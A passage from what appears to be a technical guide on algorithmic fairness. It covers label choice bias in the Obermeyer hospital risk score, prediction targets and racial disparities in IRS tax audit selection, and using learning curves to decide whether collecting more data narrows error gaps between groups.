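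The researchers used a large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as white, all of them insured. The score used age, sex and the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

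Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same score by counting their active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The researchers calculated from earlier studies that the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

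A check of selection rates would not have revealed this. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff, so the AIR was about 1.6 in their favour. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2, so a programme for the sick should have selected them at an even higher rate.

### Why an accurate prediction of cost was unfair

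The manufacturer had trained the score to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and it did this well for both Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

Sick people generally cost more, but spending understates how ill Black patients are. Annual spending on them was $1,801 lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research to explain these differences. Poorer patients have more trouble arranging transport, time off work and child care, and Black patients have well-documented reasons to distrust the health system. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

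A model that predicts spending correctly must therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill white patient. More data or a better training method would only make the model predict spending more precisely.

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide for health organisations by Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, calls this "label choice bias", a mismatch between the ideal target and the one a model predicts. The team found it far more common in their work than models that predict the right target badly for some groups. Routine tests assume the recorded target is the right one, so somebody has to decide what the model *should* predict and find a way to measure it. The underlying question is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure, which social scientists call construct validity.

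### Three targets with the same inputs

To see how much the target matters, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the hospital's data, again without race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile in the remaining third of the data.

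| Model's target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the top group. As with the Monitor's subsets of features, the developer needs data on race only to compare the models.

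The researchers slightly overstate the case when they describe the models' performance as similar across all outcomes. The top group under the chronic-conditions model accounts for 41% more of the population's conditions than the top group under the total-cost model, but 27% less of its costs. That loss would matter to an insurer that only wanted to find expensive patients.

Whether the loss matters depends on what the programme is for. The manufacturer had a reason to predict cost, because care management is partly meant to save money. But the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues cite suggests that these programmes don't reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that end in emergency care, and increase spending on primary care and help at home. For a hospital that wants to prevent such emergencies, avoidable cost is a better target than total cost, even on financial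 grounds. The model trained on avoidable cost finds 15% more of those costs and 24% more of the chronic conditions than the total-cost model, and raises the Black share to 21%. Even the chronic-conditions model finds almost as much avoidable cost as the total-cost model.

When the target changes from total cost to chronic conditions, the white share of the top group falls from 85.9% to 73.3%. If places are limited, some white patients with high expected bills lose theirs to sicker patients, so the *Playbook*'s claim that retrained models "just work better, for everyone" can't be literally true. The programme as a whole does work better if its purpose is to help the sick.

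Illness is also only a stand-in for how much each patient would gain from the programme, which is what the hospital wants to know. To estimate that gain, a developer would have to compare patients' health with what it would have been without the extra help. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which the three-model experiment doesn't test. Someone with five stable conditions might gain less than someone with one condition that is getting out of control.

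### The 46.5% figure and the manufacturer's retraining

In the abstract of their 2019 study, Obermeyer and colleagues state that remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a separate simulation, not from a retrained model. They compared white patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it, and gave a white patient's place to a Black patient whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

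No hospital could choose patients this way, because the swaps depend on illnesses recorded in the year that the score is supposed to predict. They also use each patient's race. The simulation shows how unequal the original score was, while the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a developer can achieve by changing the target. (The starting points differ too, since the researchers' own total-cost model began at 14.1%, not 17.7%.)

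After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide. In these data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but changed the target to an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They published no accuracy figures for the new index, so its effect on the accuracy of cost predictions is unknown. When the paper appeared, they were still working on a version that the manufacturer could release.

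A recent reanalysis suggests that predicting health instead of cost removes most of the gap between Black and white patients, but perhaps not all of it. Because the patient records are confidential, the original researchers released synthetic records generated to resemble the real ones. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used these records to train two models that differed only in what they were trained to predict, and converted the cost model's output into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The cost model underestimated the number of conditions by about 0.60 more for Black patients than for white patients. For the health model, the difference was 0.13, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.25.

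The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a gap that a check for race alone would have missed. The health model had no detectable gap between the sexes.

Modenesi and colleagues also found that the manufacturer's score put Black patients at a disadvantage in two ways. They grouped patients who were similar in the features that predict illness. In one group, patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, the score underestimated illness for both races, by 0.78 conditions on average. This group contained 49% of the Black patients' records, compared with 33% of the white patients'. Within the group, the underestimate was also 0.61 conditions larger for Black patients than for white patients. The score overestimated illness in healthier patients, so its average error across all patients was close to zero. These results describe the synthetic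 data and may not hold exactly for the hospital's real patients.

*Assessing risk, automating racism*, Benjamin's commentary in the same issue of *Science* as the original study, attributes the harm to designers and adopters who don't think carefully about systemic racism. On that view, changing what the score predicts is at best a partial remedy. It can change who gets a place in the programme, but by itself it doesn't change how much care equally ill patients receive elsewhere.

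### How to test a target

Black and colleagues point out in their 2023 survey that a developer can test a proposed target before training any model. The developer chooses other measures of the real goal, regresses the target on them using past records, and checks whether the relationship differs between groups. In its simplest form, the hospital's regression would be

cost = *a* + *b* × (number of chronic conditions) + *c* × (1 if the patient is Black, 0 if white).

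The coefficient *c* is the average cost for Black patients minus the average cost for white patients with the same number of conditions. If *c* is close to zero, cost represents illness about equally well for both groups. In the hospital's data, it was −$1,801. Fitting a separate line for each group would also show whether an extra condition adds less to one group's costs than to the other's. A bank could run the same test on "no missed payment in the first six months" by checking whether men and women who eventually repaid in full were equally likely to meet that standard.

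The size of the difference depends on how need is measured. It shrank to $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses instead of the same number of illnesses, so trying several measures is worthwhile.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before deployment, sets three conditions for a measure of need. The measure must not be derived from the training label or the features used to construct that label. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than use of services. It must also come from outside the model's data pipeline. If no available measure meets all three conditions, the test is informative only, and the developer should look for a better measure before treating the result as conclusive.

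By this standard, the count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure, because it includes only diagnosed conditions, and patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis among the ways that barriers to care distort medical data. If doctors miss more of Black patients' illnesses, the count understates those patients' needs, the true spending gap is larger than $1,801, and a model trained on the count reproduces part of the bias. An audit against the same count would not reveal this. As Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge, their audit worked only because the data contained a better outcome than cost. Laboratory results help because they measure illness more directly, but they exist only for patients someone decided to test.

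There is still little research on such problems. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) observe in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* that work on deep learning in health care has mostly modified models, training or thresholds, and that few substantial efforts have addressed bias in the data themselves.

### Labels that people and institutions assign

A label can mislead in the same way when it records somebody's decision. Police departments don't have a record of every crime, so a model meant to predict crime may instead predict arrests, which also depend on where officers patrol. A hiring model may learn supervisors' ratings, and a content filter may learn the judgements of the people who labelled its training examples.

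Whether errors in the labels are unfair depends on how they are distributed. Suppose a person has a true chance *p* of being a positive case, the records miss a share *m* of true positives, and they wrongly mark a share *f* of the others as positive. The chance of a positive label is then

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If *m* and *f* are the same for everybody and sum to less than 1, people with a higher *p* still have a higher chance of a positive label. The errors make learning harder, but a model with enough data can still rank people correctly. If the error rates differ between groups, the ranking becomes unfair. For example, suppose 20% of residents in each of two districts commit an offence, and the police catch 60% of offenders in one district and 30% in the other. With no wrongful arrests, the arrest rates are 12% and 6%. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate residents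 of the first district as twice as risky, although residents of both districts offend at the same rate.

This explains a counterintuitive remedy that Black and colleagues describe. Liu and Wang identify the group that probably has the noisiest labels, then add errors to the other groups' labels. Making the errors more similar across groups improved fairness and often accuracy.

The hospital's enrolment records give a quantified example of a label that reflects human decisions. About 1.3% of the patient records in the sample led to enrolment. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the enrolled patients with those that four other rules would have selected for the same number of places. Two of the rules took the same number of patients from each percentile of the manufacturer's score as the hospital had, and changed only which patients were selected within each percentile.

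| Enrolment rule | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Random choice within each percentile | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions within each percentile | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

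The researchers credit doctors with correcting a small part of the score's bias, but their test found no statistically significant difference between the share of enrolled patients who were Black and the share expected if patients had been chosen at random. A model trained to imitate past enrolment would have left out many of the sickest patients. Doctors were only partly responsible for these omissions, because enrolment also depended on practical matters such as which clinic a patient used and whether the patient lived in a nursing home.

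The table also contains the best evidence here for a gain without a trade-off. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions within each percentile, instead of choosing at random, nearly doubles the share of chronic conditions covered and raises the Black share of those chosen by more than eight percentage points, while the share of costs stays at 4.4%. A hospital that wanted only to find expensive patients would do better to enrol those with the highest predicted costs, but this hospital's actual enrolment captured just 2.9% of costs.

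## Tax audits: predicting the amount owed instead of whether tax is owed

The makers of the hospital score needed a separate measure of illness to stop predicting cost. A tax agency can change its prediction target using data it already has, because past audit records show both whether a taxpayer owed more than they reported and how much more. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compared these two targets using data from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency.

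Since the 1970s the IRS has used statistical models to help choose which tax returns to audit. These have been classifiers that estimate the probability that a return understates the tax due. A regression model instead predicts the amount understated, in dollars.

### Random audits and fairness across incomes

Ordinary audits make poor training data for the same reason that a bank's past loans do: the IRS learns the truth mainly about people it already suspected. Black and colleagues therefore used the National Research Program, in which examiners check a random sample of returns almost line by line. It gave them about 71,900 returns from 2010 to 2014, with weights that make the sample represent all taxpayers. (Even these audits miss some evasion by the highest earners.)

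In the random audits, the share of returns understating tax by more than $200 rises with income, and the average understatement is largest in the top tenth of earners. But after 2010, the IRS's actual audits covered a larger share of people with incomes between about $7,000 and $26,000 than of any better-off tenth of the population.

Income is not a protected attribute, and few people would insist that the IRS audit every income group equally. The researchers use vertical equity, the public finance principle of treating people in different circumstances in appropriately different ways. They look at whether audit rates rise with income and how closely a model's choices match those of an "oracle", an imaginary auditor who knows what everybody owes. They acknowledge that this standard isn't based on a full analysis of who bears the burden of audits. A poor family waiting for a frozen refund,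 for example, may suffer more than a rich family with an accountant.

Each model ranked the returns in a held-out quarter of the data, and the researchers simulated auditing the top 0.644%. This was the average audit rate for the period, equivalent to about 1.1 million audits a year. The main models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

| Model | Audit rates by income | Tax found per year | Audits finding $200 or less | Cost to the IRS |
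|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, similar to the IRS's older method | Rise roughly with income | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest classifier | Highest in the lower middle and middle, almost zero in the top fifth | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Same, trained for demographic parity | Almost zero in the top four tenths | $2.8 billion | 8.0% | $0.07 billion |
| Same, trained for equal true positive rates | More evenly spread, still too low at the top | $0.7 billion | 12.4% | $0.15 billion |
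| Same, trained for equalized odds | More evenly spread, still too low at the top | $0.5 billion | 13.6% | $0.15 billion |
| Random forest regression | Rise almost steadily, close to the oracle's | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| Oracle | Highest at the top, at about 2% | $29.4 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

The random forest classifier is much better than the linear one at the task it was trained for, since only 3.5% of its audits find nothing significant. But its audits find half as much money as the linear classifier's. Among people who had understated their tax, it selects for audit 5.6% of those with incomes between $26,000 and $36,000 and practically none of those with incomes above $126,000.

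Adding fairness constraints during training made matters worse. The method is designed to equalise rates across all of a model's yes-or-no predictions, and the model trained for demographic parity did flag between 35% and 37% of every income group in the training data. But the IRS audits fewer than one taxpayer in a hundred, and the constraint doesn't control who ranks at the very top. Adjusting thresholds after training failed for a related reason. It mostly leaves the most confident predictions unchanged, so under two of the three fairness criteria the mix of incomes among the audited taxpayers didn't change.

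The researchers also tried a direct rule that no income group may have a lower audit rate than the group below it. This cost only $50 million in revenue but achieved little, because the way to follow the rule with the least lost revenue was to audit everyone from the fourth income decile up at the same rate.

The regression, with no fairness constraint, found more than three times as much tax as the random forest classifier and came closest to the oracle's choices. A second regression, built from gradient-boosted trees, found the same amount with slightly fewer fruitless audits (20%).

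### Why probability and dollars give different rankings

Suppose the IRS can audit ten returns out of twenty. Ten of the twenty are simple, and each has a 90% chance of an error worth $500. The other ten come from business owners, and each return has a 40% chance of an error worth $20,000.

| Ranking | Returns audited | Errors expected | Tax expected | Fruitless audits expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
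| By probability | Ten simple returns | 9 | $4,500 | 1 |
| By expected dollars | Ten business returns | 4 | $80,000 | 6 |

Auditing a simple return is worth 0.9 × $500 = $450 on average, and auditing a business return is worth 0.4 × $20,000 = $8,000. A classifier counts both kinds of error equally, so it always ranks the simple returns higher.

This doesn't fully explain the results, since in the real data high earners also misreport *more often*. Their errors are also harder to predict, which explains the rest. Imagine that half of all rich taxpayers misreport but nothing on their returns shows which half, so each gets a score of 50%. Only a quarter of poorer taxpayers misreport, but a few of them make a recognisable mistake and score 95%. If the budget covers very few audits, the classifier selects only poorer taxpayers. Black and colleagues suggest that better information about high earners,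 such as reports from offshore banks, would reduce this problem.

Another way to make a classifier take the amount owed into account is to raise the minimum amount that counts as a misreport. At $5,000, the random forest classifier concentrated audits even more on poorer taxpayers. At $10,000, it switched almost entirely to high earners and found about as much tax as the regression, but the researchers classed 64% of its audits as fruitless.

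### What the regression costs

If the IRS followed the regression's ranking, about 260,000 audits a year would find nothing significant, compared with about 40,000 if it followed the random forest classifier's. Audits are often stressful and sometimes expensive for the taxpayer.

The regression's audits are also harder to carry out. The IRS handles many audits of low earners by post, asking for proof that they qualify for a tax credit. Audits of high earners more often involve meetings and specialised examiners, and audits of the top tenth of earners cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. The regression's audits would cost $500 million a year in examiners' time, compared with about $125 million for the audits the IRS actually did, calculated the same way.

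The regression lost its advantage when the budget was fixed at $125 million instead of at a number of audits. If the IRS followed each model's ranking, it would find $3.7 billion with the random forest classifier and $2.2 billion with the regression. Ranking returns by predicted dollars per dollar of audit cost raised the regression's total to $21.1 billion, but nearly all the audits then fell on low earners. The $21.1 billion is probably too high, because the revenue figures come from line-by-line research audits and the cost figures from ordinary ones, and a cheap audit by post won't uncover everything that a thorough one does.

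So predicting the amount owed improves both revenue and fairness only if the IRS can spend more on each audit. By these estimates, the extra spending would bring in many times its cost, but the IRS can't necessarily spend the tax it collects.

Auditing poor people costs the IRS little partly because it chooses to treat an unanswered letter as an admission and count the audit as successful. Black and colleagues cite a study of postal audits in which up to 75% of taxpayers were found non-compliant because the letter was undeliverable or the reply was missing or inadequate.

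They also doubt that the IRS's general prediction model caused its focus on low earners, because the most similar linear classifier selects more high earners. Most of the excess in audits of low earners disappeared when they removed Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) claimants with little or no business income from the data. The EITC is a payment to low- and middle-income workers that depends on their income and number of children. The IRS selects most of its EITC audits with a separate automated system.

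### The racial gap in audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied those audits in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, using about 148 million returns for 2014, about 780,000 ordinary audits, and the same random audits as the income study.

The IRS doesn't record race, so the team estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. The calculation starts with the odds that any taxpayer is Black and multiplies them by three ratios:

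odds = population odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio.

Each ratio measures how much more common the name or neighbourhood is among Black people than among others. For example, if 12% of the population is Black and the three ratios are 3, 2 and 2, the odds that the person is Black are (0.12 / 0.88) × 3 × 2 × 2, or about 1.6, which is a probability of 62%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each racial group. This isn't quite true, but the results barely changed when the team used other methods.

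The team then estimated the gap in two ways. The first method counted each return partly toward each group, as the Monitor did with Upstart's applicants, and gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. This understates the gap, because among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits those who actually are Black more often. The second method fitted a straight line to audit rates against the probabilities, and gave a gap of 1.34 percentage points instead of 0.81. This overstates the gap, because people with higher probabilities face more audits even within one racial group. The researchers checked the direction of both errors using about 2.5 million taxpayers whose self-reported race appears in North Carolina's voter records. They conclude that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

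Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more than most other people, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates. About 70% comes from differences among claimants, whose audit rates were 3.00% for Black taxpayers and 1.04% for others. The IRS selects claimants for audit with a largely automated system that doesn't use race. Even among claimants who had underreported similar amounts, it audited Black taxpayers more often.

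### Overclaimed credits or all unpaid tax

An EITC claimant can underpay by claiming too much credit, such as for a child who doesn't qualify, or by hiding income. Elzayn and colleagues trained two random forest regressions on the same random audits, one to predict the dollars of overclaimed credits and the other to predict all underreported tax. They used each to select 1.45% of claimants, the actual audit rate. They also ranked the returns by the true amounts, as an oracle would. The audit rates below use the first, lower estimate of the racial gap.

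| How returns are ranked | Audit rate: Black, non-Black | Average underreported tax per audit | Audits finding hidden business income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84%, 1.09% | $5,952 | 31% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45%, 1.71% | $10,164 | 84% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31%, 1.23% | $9,595 | 27% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74%, 1.63% | $22,578 | 86% |

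Changing the objective reverses the gap and raises the tax found per audit by about 70%. It doesn't increase the share of fruitless audits in this comparison. About 10% of the returns selected for total underreporting had no underreporting, compared with 11% of those selected for overclaimed credits.

The reversal happens because the two groups tend to make different errors. About 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 16% of others. The researchers think family structure and the credit's rules partly explain this. An unmarried person generally can't claim a partner's child, even if they help support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. The people who owe the most hide so much business income that they appear poor enough to qualify for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black. The maximum credit limits how much anyone can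 overclaim, but not how much income they can hide.

In the income study, audits became fairer when the model predicted dollars instead of probability. Here both models predict dollars, and the racial gap depends on which dollars they predict. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that predicting the amount of overclaimed credit instead of its probability caused the gap.

The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, but according to public documents, its main EITC audit system is meant to find people who don't qualify for credits. Actual audit rates are also close to those of the model that predicts overclaimed credits.

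The objective explains only part of the gap in audit rates, and prediction errors probably add to it. Ranking by true overclaims produces a gap of 1.1 percentage points, while the IRS's audits had one of about 2.0. Errors also widen the gap under the other objective, total underreporting. With perfect knowledge, that ranking would select non-Black claimants at 2.2 times the rate of Black claimants, but the trained model selects them at 3.8 times the rate. Neither objective would therefore equalize audit rates, though a mixture of the two might come closer.

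As in the income study, changing the objective would make audits more expensive. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, and any other EITC audit about $23. The change would raise the share of audits that go to these business returns from 3% to 93%, and the average cost per audit roughly tenfold. The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost. But if the IRS had to keep its spending constant, it could afford only about a tenth as many audits, and would find less tax in total unless each one turned up around $60,000. A compromise is to keep the share of business returns at its current level. In tests, the model for total underreporting then selected more Black taxpayers than it did without this limit, but the racial gap was still smaller than in the IRS's own audits.

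### What the IRS did

In a September 2023 letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) said its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised to cut postal audits of refundable credits substantially, and said it had changed how its risk score uses information about where children live. It also announced pilots of two new selection methods and promised to publish the results. In *Prepared Remarks* to a Treasury advisory committee, IRS commissioner Werfel (2023) said the agency would use estimated race only to analyse past audits, never to choose whom to audit.

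One of the pilots follows the study's suggestion fairly closely. According to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), it began in August 2024 and uses machine learning to select credit claimants for audits of their business expenses. The IRS conducts these audits by mail, which could avoid much of the extra cost. The other pilot tests a machine-learning model for finding people who don't qualify for credits, so it keeps the old objective but aims for better predictions. TIGTA confirmed that the IRS had reduced EITC audits significantly, but in May 2025 the IRS had no pilot results and no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap.

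The way the IRS measures success may also preserve the gap. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, points out in *Tax Enforcement* (2024) that the IRS aims for few fruitless audits but counts an audit as a success when the taxpayer doesn't answer its letters. IRS research suggests that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Because the agency plans future audits partly from past results, it may keep selecting people who don't answer instead of people who owe money. GAO made six recommendations, including that the IRS calculate its results separately without these cases. The IRS accepted all six, but GAO lists them all as open, and its latest progress notes date from January 2025.

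Neither watchdog reports a new measurement of the racial gap, so it is unclear whether the changes have narrowed it. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that middle earners are still the least likely to be audited.

Conditions in 2026 favour cheap audits of credits over expensive audits of business income. The IRS lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025, according to *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026), and its audit revenue fell by $3.5 billion that fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Meanwhile, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the share of refundable credits paid improperly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025. Concern over such payments had earlier led Congress and both watchdogs to push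 for more EITC audits, and had influenced how IRS staff set the selection system's priorities, according to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024).

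## Collecting more data for the groups a model serves badly

In the hospital and tax cases, the models were predicting the wrong thing. A model can also have a sensible target but predict it less accurately for one group. Developers often respond by constraining the model until its error rates match across groups. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) argues that developers should first find out where the extra errors come from, because better data may remove them and make the model more accurate as well. Making the model fairer then requires spending money on data but doesn't reduce accuracy.

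### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a bank drew many samples of 1,000 past loans and trained a model on each. The models would make different decisions about some applicants. Chen and colleagues take the majority decision for each applicant and compare it with the Bayes-optimal decision, the best possible with the same features. This lets them split a group's errors into three parts.

Statistical bias, which doesn't imply prejudice, is the error that arises where the majority decision differs from the Bayes-optimal one. It usually means that the model is too simple, and the remedy is a more flexible one. If repayment rises steadily with income among men, but rises and then falls among women, a weighted sum of features can fit the men well and the women badly, however many loans the bank has on record.

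Variance is the error caused by individual models, each trained on a different sample, departing from the majority prediction. It tends to be large when a group is small or its members differ a lot, because each model then depends heavily on which members were in its sample. Collecting more examples from that group reduces the variance.

Noise is the Bayes error, the error that remains even with the Bayes-optimal decision rule. More loan records or a better model would not reduce it, so the bank has to measure something new, such as rent payments.

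For each group,

error = noise + bias + variance,

and the gap between two groups is the absolute value of

(difference in noise) + (difference in bias) + (difference in variance).

For yes-or-no decisions, the full formula also weights noise and variance. The weight on variance is negative where the majority of models is wrong, because a model that disagrees with the majority is then right.

If noise differs between two groups, a model without new information can equalise their errors only by having more bias or variance than the Bayes-optimal model. Chen and colleagues point out that most fairness methods accept this extra bias or variance to equalise errors, which they consider justified only if the model is already close to Bayes-optimal and no further measurements are possible.

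A developer can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but bias and noise are hard to separate. Two models with the same features have the same noise, so if a more flexible model narrows the gap, the improvement must come from bias or variance.

### Predicting what more data would achieve

A learning curve shows how error falls as the training data grow. Chen and colleagues fit a separate curve for each group:

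error = floor + α × *n*^(−β),

where *n* is the number of records from the group, and α and β describe how large the avoidable error is and how fast it shrinks. The floor is the noise plus any bias that would remain with unlimited data.

Suppose a bank's model is wrong about 12% of men and 20% of women. The developer retrains it with a sixteenth and then a quarter of the women's records, and uses the results to extend the curve. The table shows two hypothetical banks for which α is 2 and β is 0.5, so every fourfold increase in data halves the gap between the error rate and its floor.

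| Women's loans on record | Error with 1/16 of them | With 1/4 | With all | Predicted with four times as many | Predicted floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 22% | 20% | 19% | 18% |

Both banks have a gap of eight percentage points. The first can cut it to three points with 1,200 more loans to women. The second would need 30,000 more to cut it to seven, so it should look for better measurements or a more flexible model instead. Real curves are less regular, and Chen and colleagues warn that the floor is hard to estimate from the amounts of data people usually have.

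*Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2020) uses such curves to divide a budget for new data between groups. In its illustration, two equally large groups have losses of 5 and 3, and the second group's curve is already flat. Spending only on the first group lowers its loss to 2 and leaves the other at 3, so the average gap between a group's loss and the overall loss falls from 1 to 0.5. Buying equal amounts of data for both groups would waste money on the second. When groups differ in size, buying data for the smaller one until the sizes match would also waste money if the smaller group's curve were flat.

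The price of a record can also differ by group. Tae and Whang give the example of face photographs, which are easier to obtain for white people than for Native Hawaiians. Their system buys data in batches and updates the curves as it goes, because new data for one group can change the model's errors on another. On several real data sets, including one for which they bought face images through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, the system achieved lower loss and smaller gaps than either simpler way of spending the same budget.

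### Income, hospital deaths and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tested their approach on three prediction tasks. The first used census records of 32,561 Americans to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. A random forest that did not use sex as a feature had an error rate 8.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. High incomes are rarer among women, so predicting a low income is more often correct for them. Among people who did earn more than $50,000, however, the model misclassified 45% of the women and 39% of the men.

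Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. The fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about four points in missed high earners and about eight points in false positives. The false-positive gap was already roughly that size, so more records of the same kind would do little to narrow it.

To find out which new measurements might help, the researchers looked for subgroups with unusually large gaps between the error rates for women and men. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. The researchers suggest that recording managers' jobs in finer categories could help.

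The second task was to predict which of 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital would die there, using the clinical notes from their first 48 hours. The model had an AUC of 0.81, but its error rates differed between ethnic groups. Group size didn't explain the differences, because Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate even though they made up only 3% of the total, compared with 71% for white patients. Death rates didn't fully explain them either, since Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but had very different error rates.

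More training data narrowed some of these gaps but did not help everywhere. Among patients whose notes were mainly about cancer, error rates ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "Other". The learning curves for these patients suggested that more notes would not necessarily reduce the error for every group, so the researchers recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed histories.

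In the last task, a model predicted reviewers' ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the model's mean squared error (the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings) was 0.358 for those books and 0.224 for books by men. The estimated floors were almost identical, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggests that the gap came from too few examples rather than from noise. The researchers then kept the number of reviews of books by men at 1,939 and raised the number for books by women from a tenth of that to the same number. The error for books by women fell far below the error for books by men, so adding data for one group can reverse a gap as well as close it.

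All of these experiments simulated data collection by holding back existing records. The "new" data therefore came from the same source as the old, which is rarely the case in real data collection.

### When a group's share of the data hardly matters

In their 2023 survey, Black and colleagues cite several papers in which larger data sets, or smaller differences in base rates, did not always reduce gaps in selection or error rates. This is partly because a group's learning curve flattens once the group has enough records, which can be surprisingly few, and adding more then changes little.

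The experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data and measured the gap in true positive rates on intact test data. Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of eight comparisons. On the census income data, removing 80% of the women widened the gap between men and women only from 8 points to 9, but removing all of them widened it to 21. In a simulation in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022), performance on the minority group likewise deteriorated badly only when almost the whole group was missing. A model trained with a fairness constraint agreed with the Bayes-optimal decision for over 90% of minority cases after milder deletions, but for only 69% when 99% of the minority's records were removed.

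A model can also learn about one group from data on another. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained existing image and text models further on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not this further training included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the further training included none from it. Changing a group's share did not reliably have a larger effect for groups that were rare in the original data or that the original model served badly, which are the groups whose share developers usually try to increase.

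A trained model converts each image or text into numbers. Alloula and colleagues argue that if these numbers are similar for two groups of people with the same outcome, what the model learns from one group also applies to the other. They prove a version of this for models in which only the final layer is retrained. They suggest measuring how far apart the groups' numbers are before paying for more data. They tested the method on images and text, so it may not work as well on tables of loan records.

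*Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on more representative data were often less fair, and that over-sampling an under-represented group could increase the bias against it.

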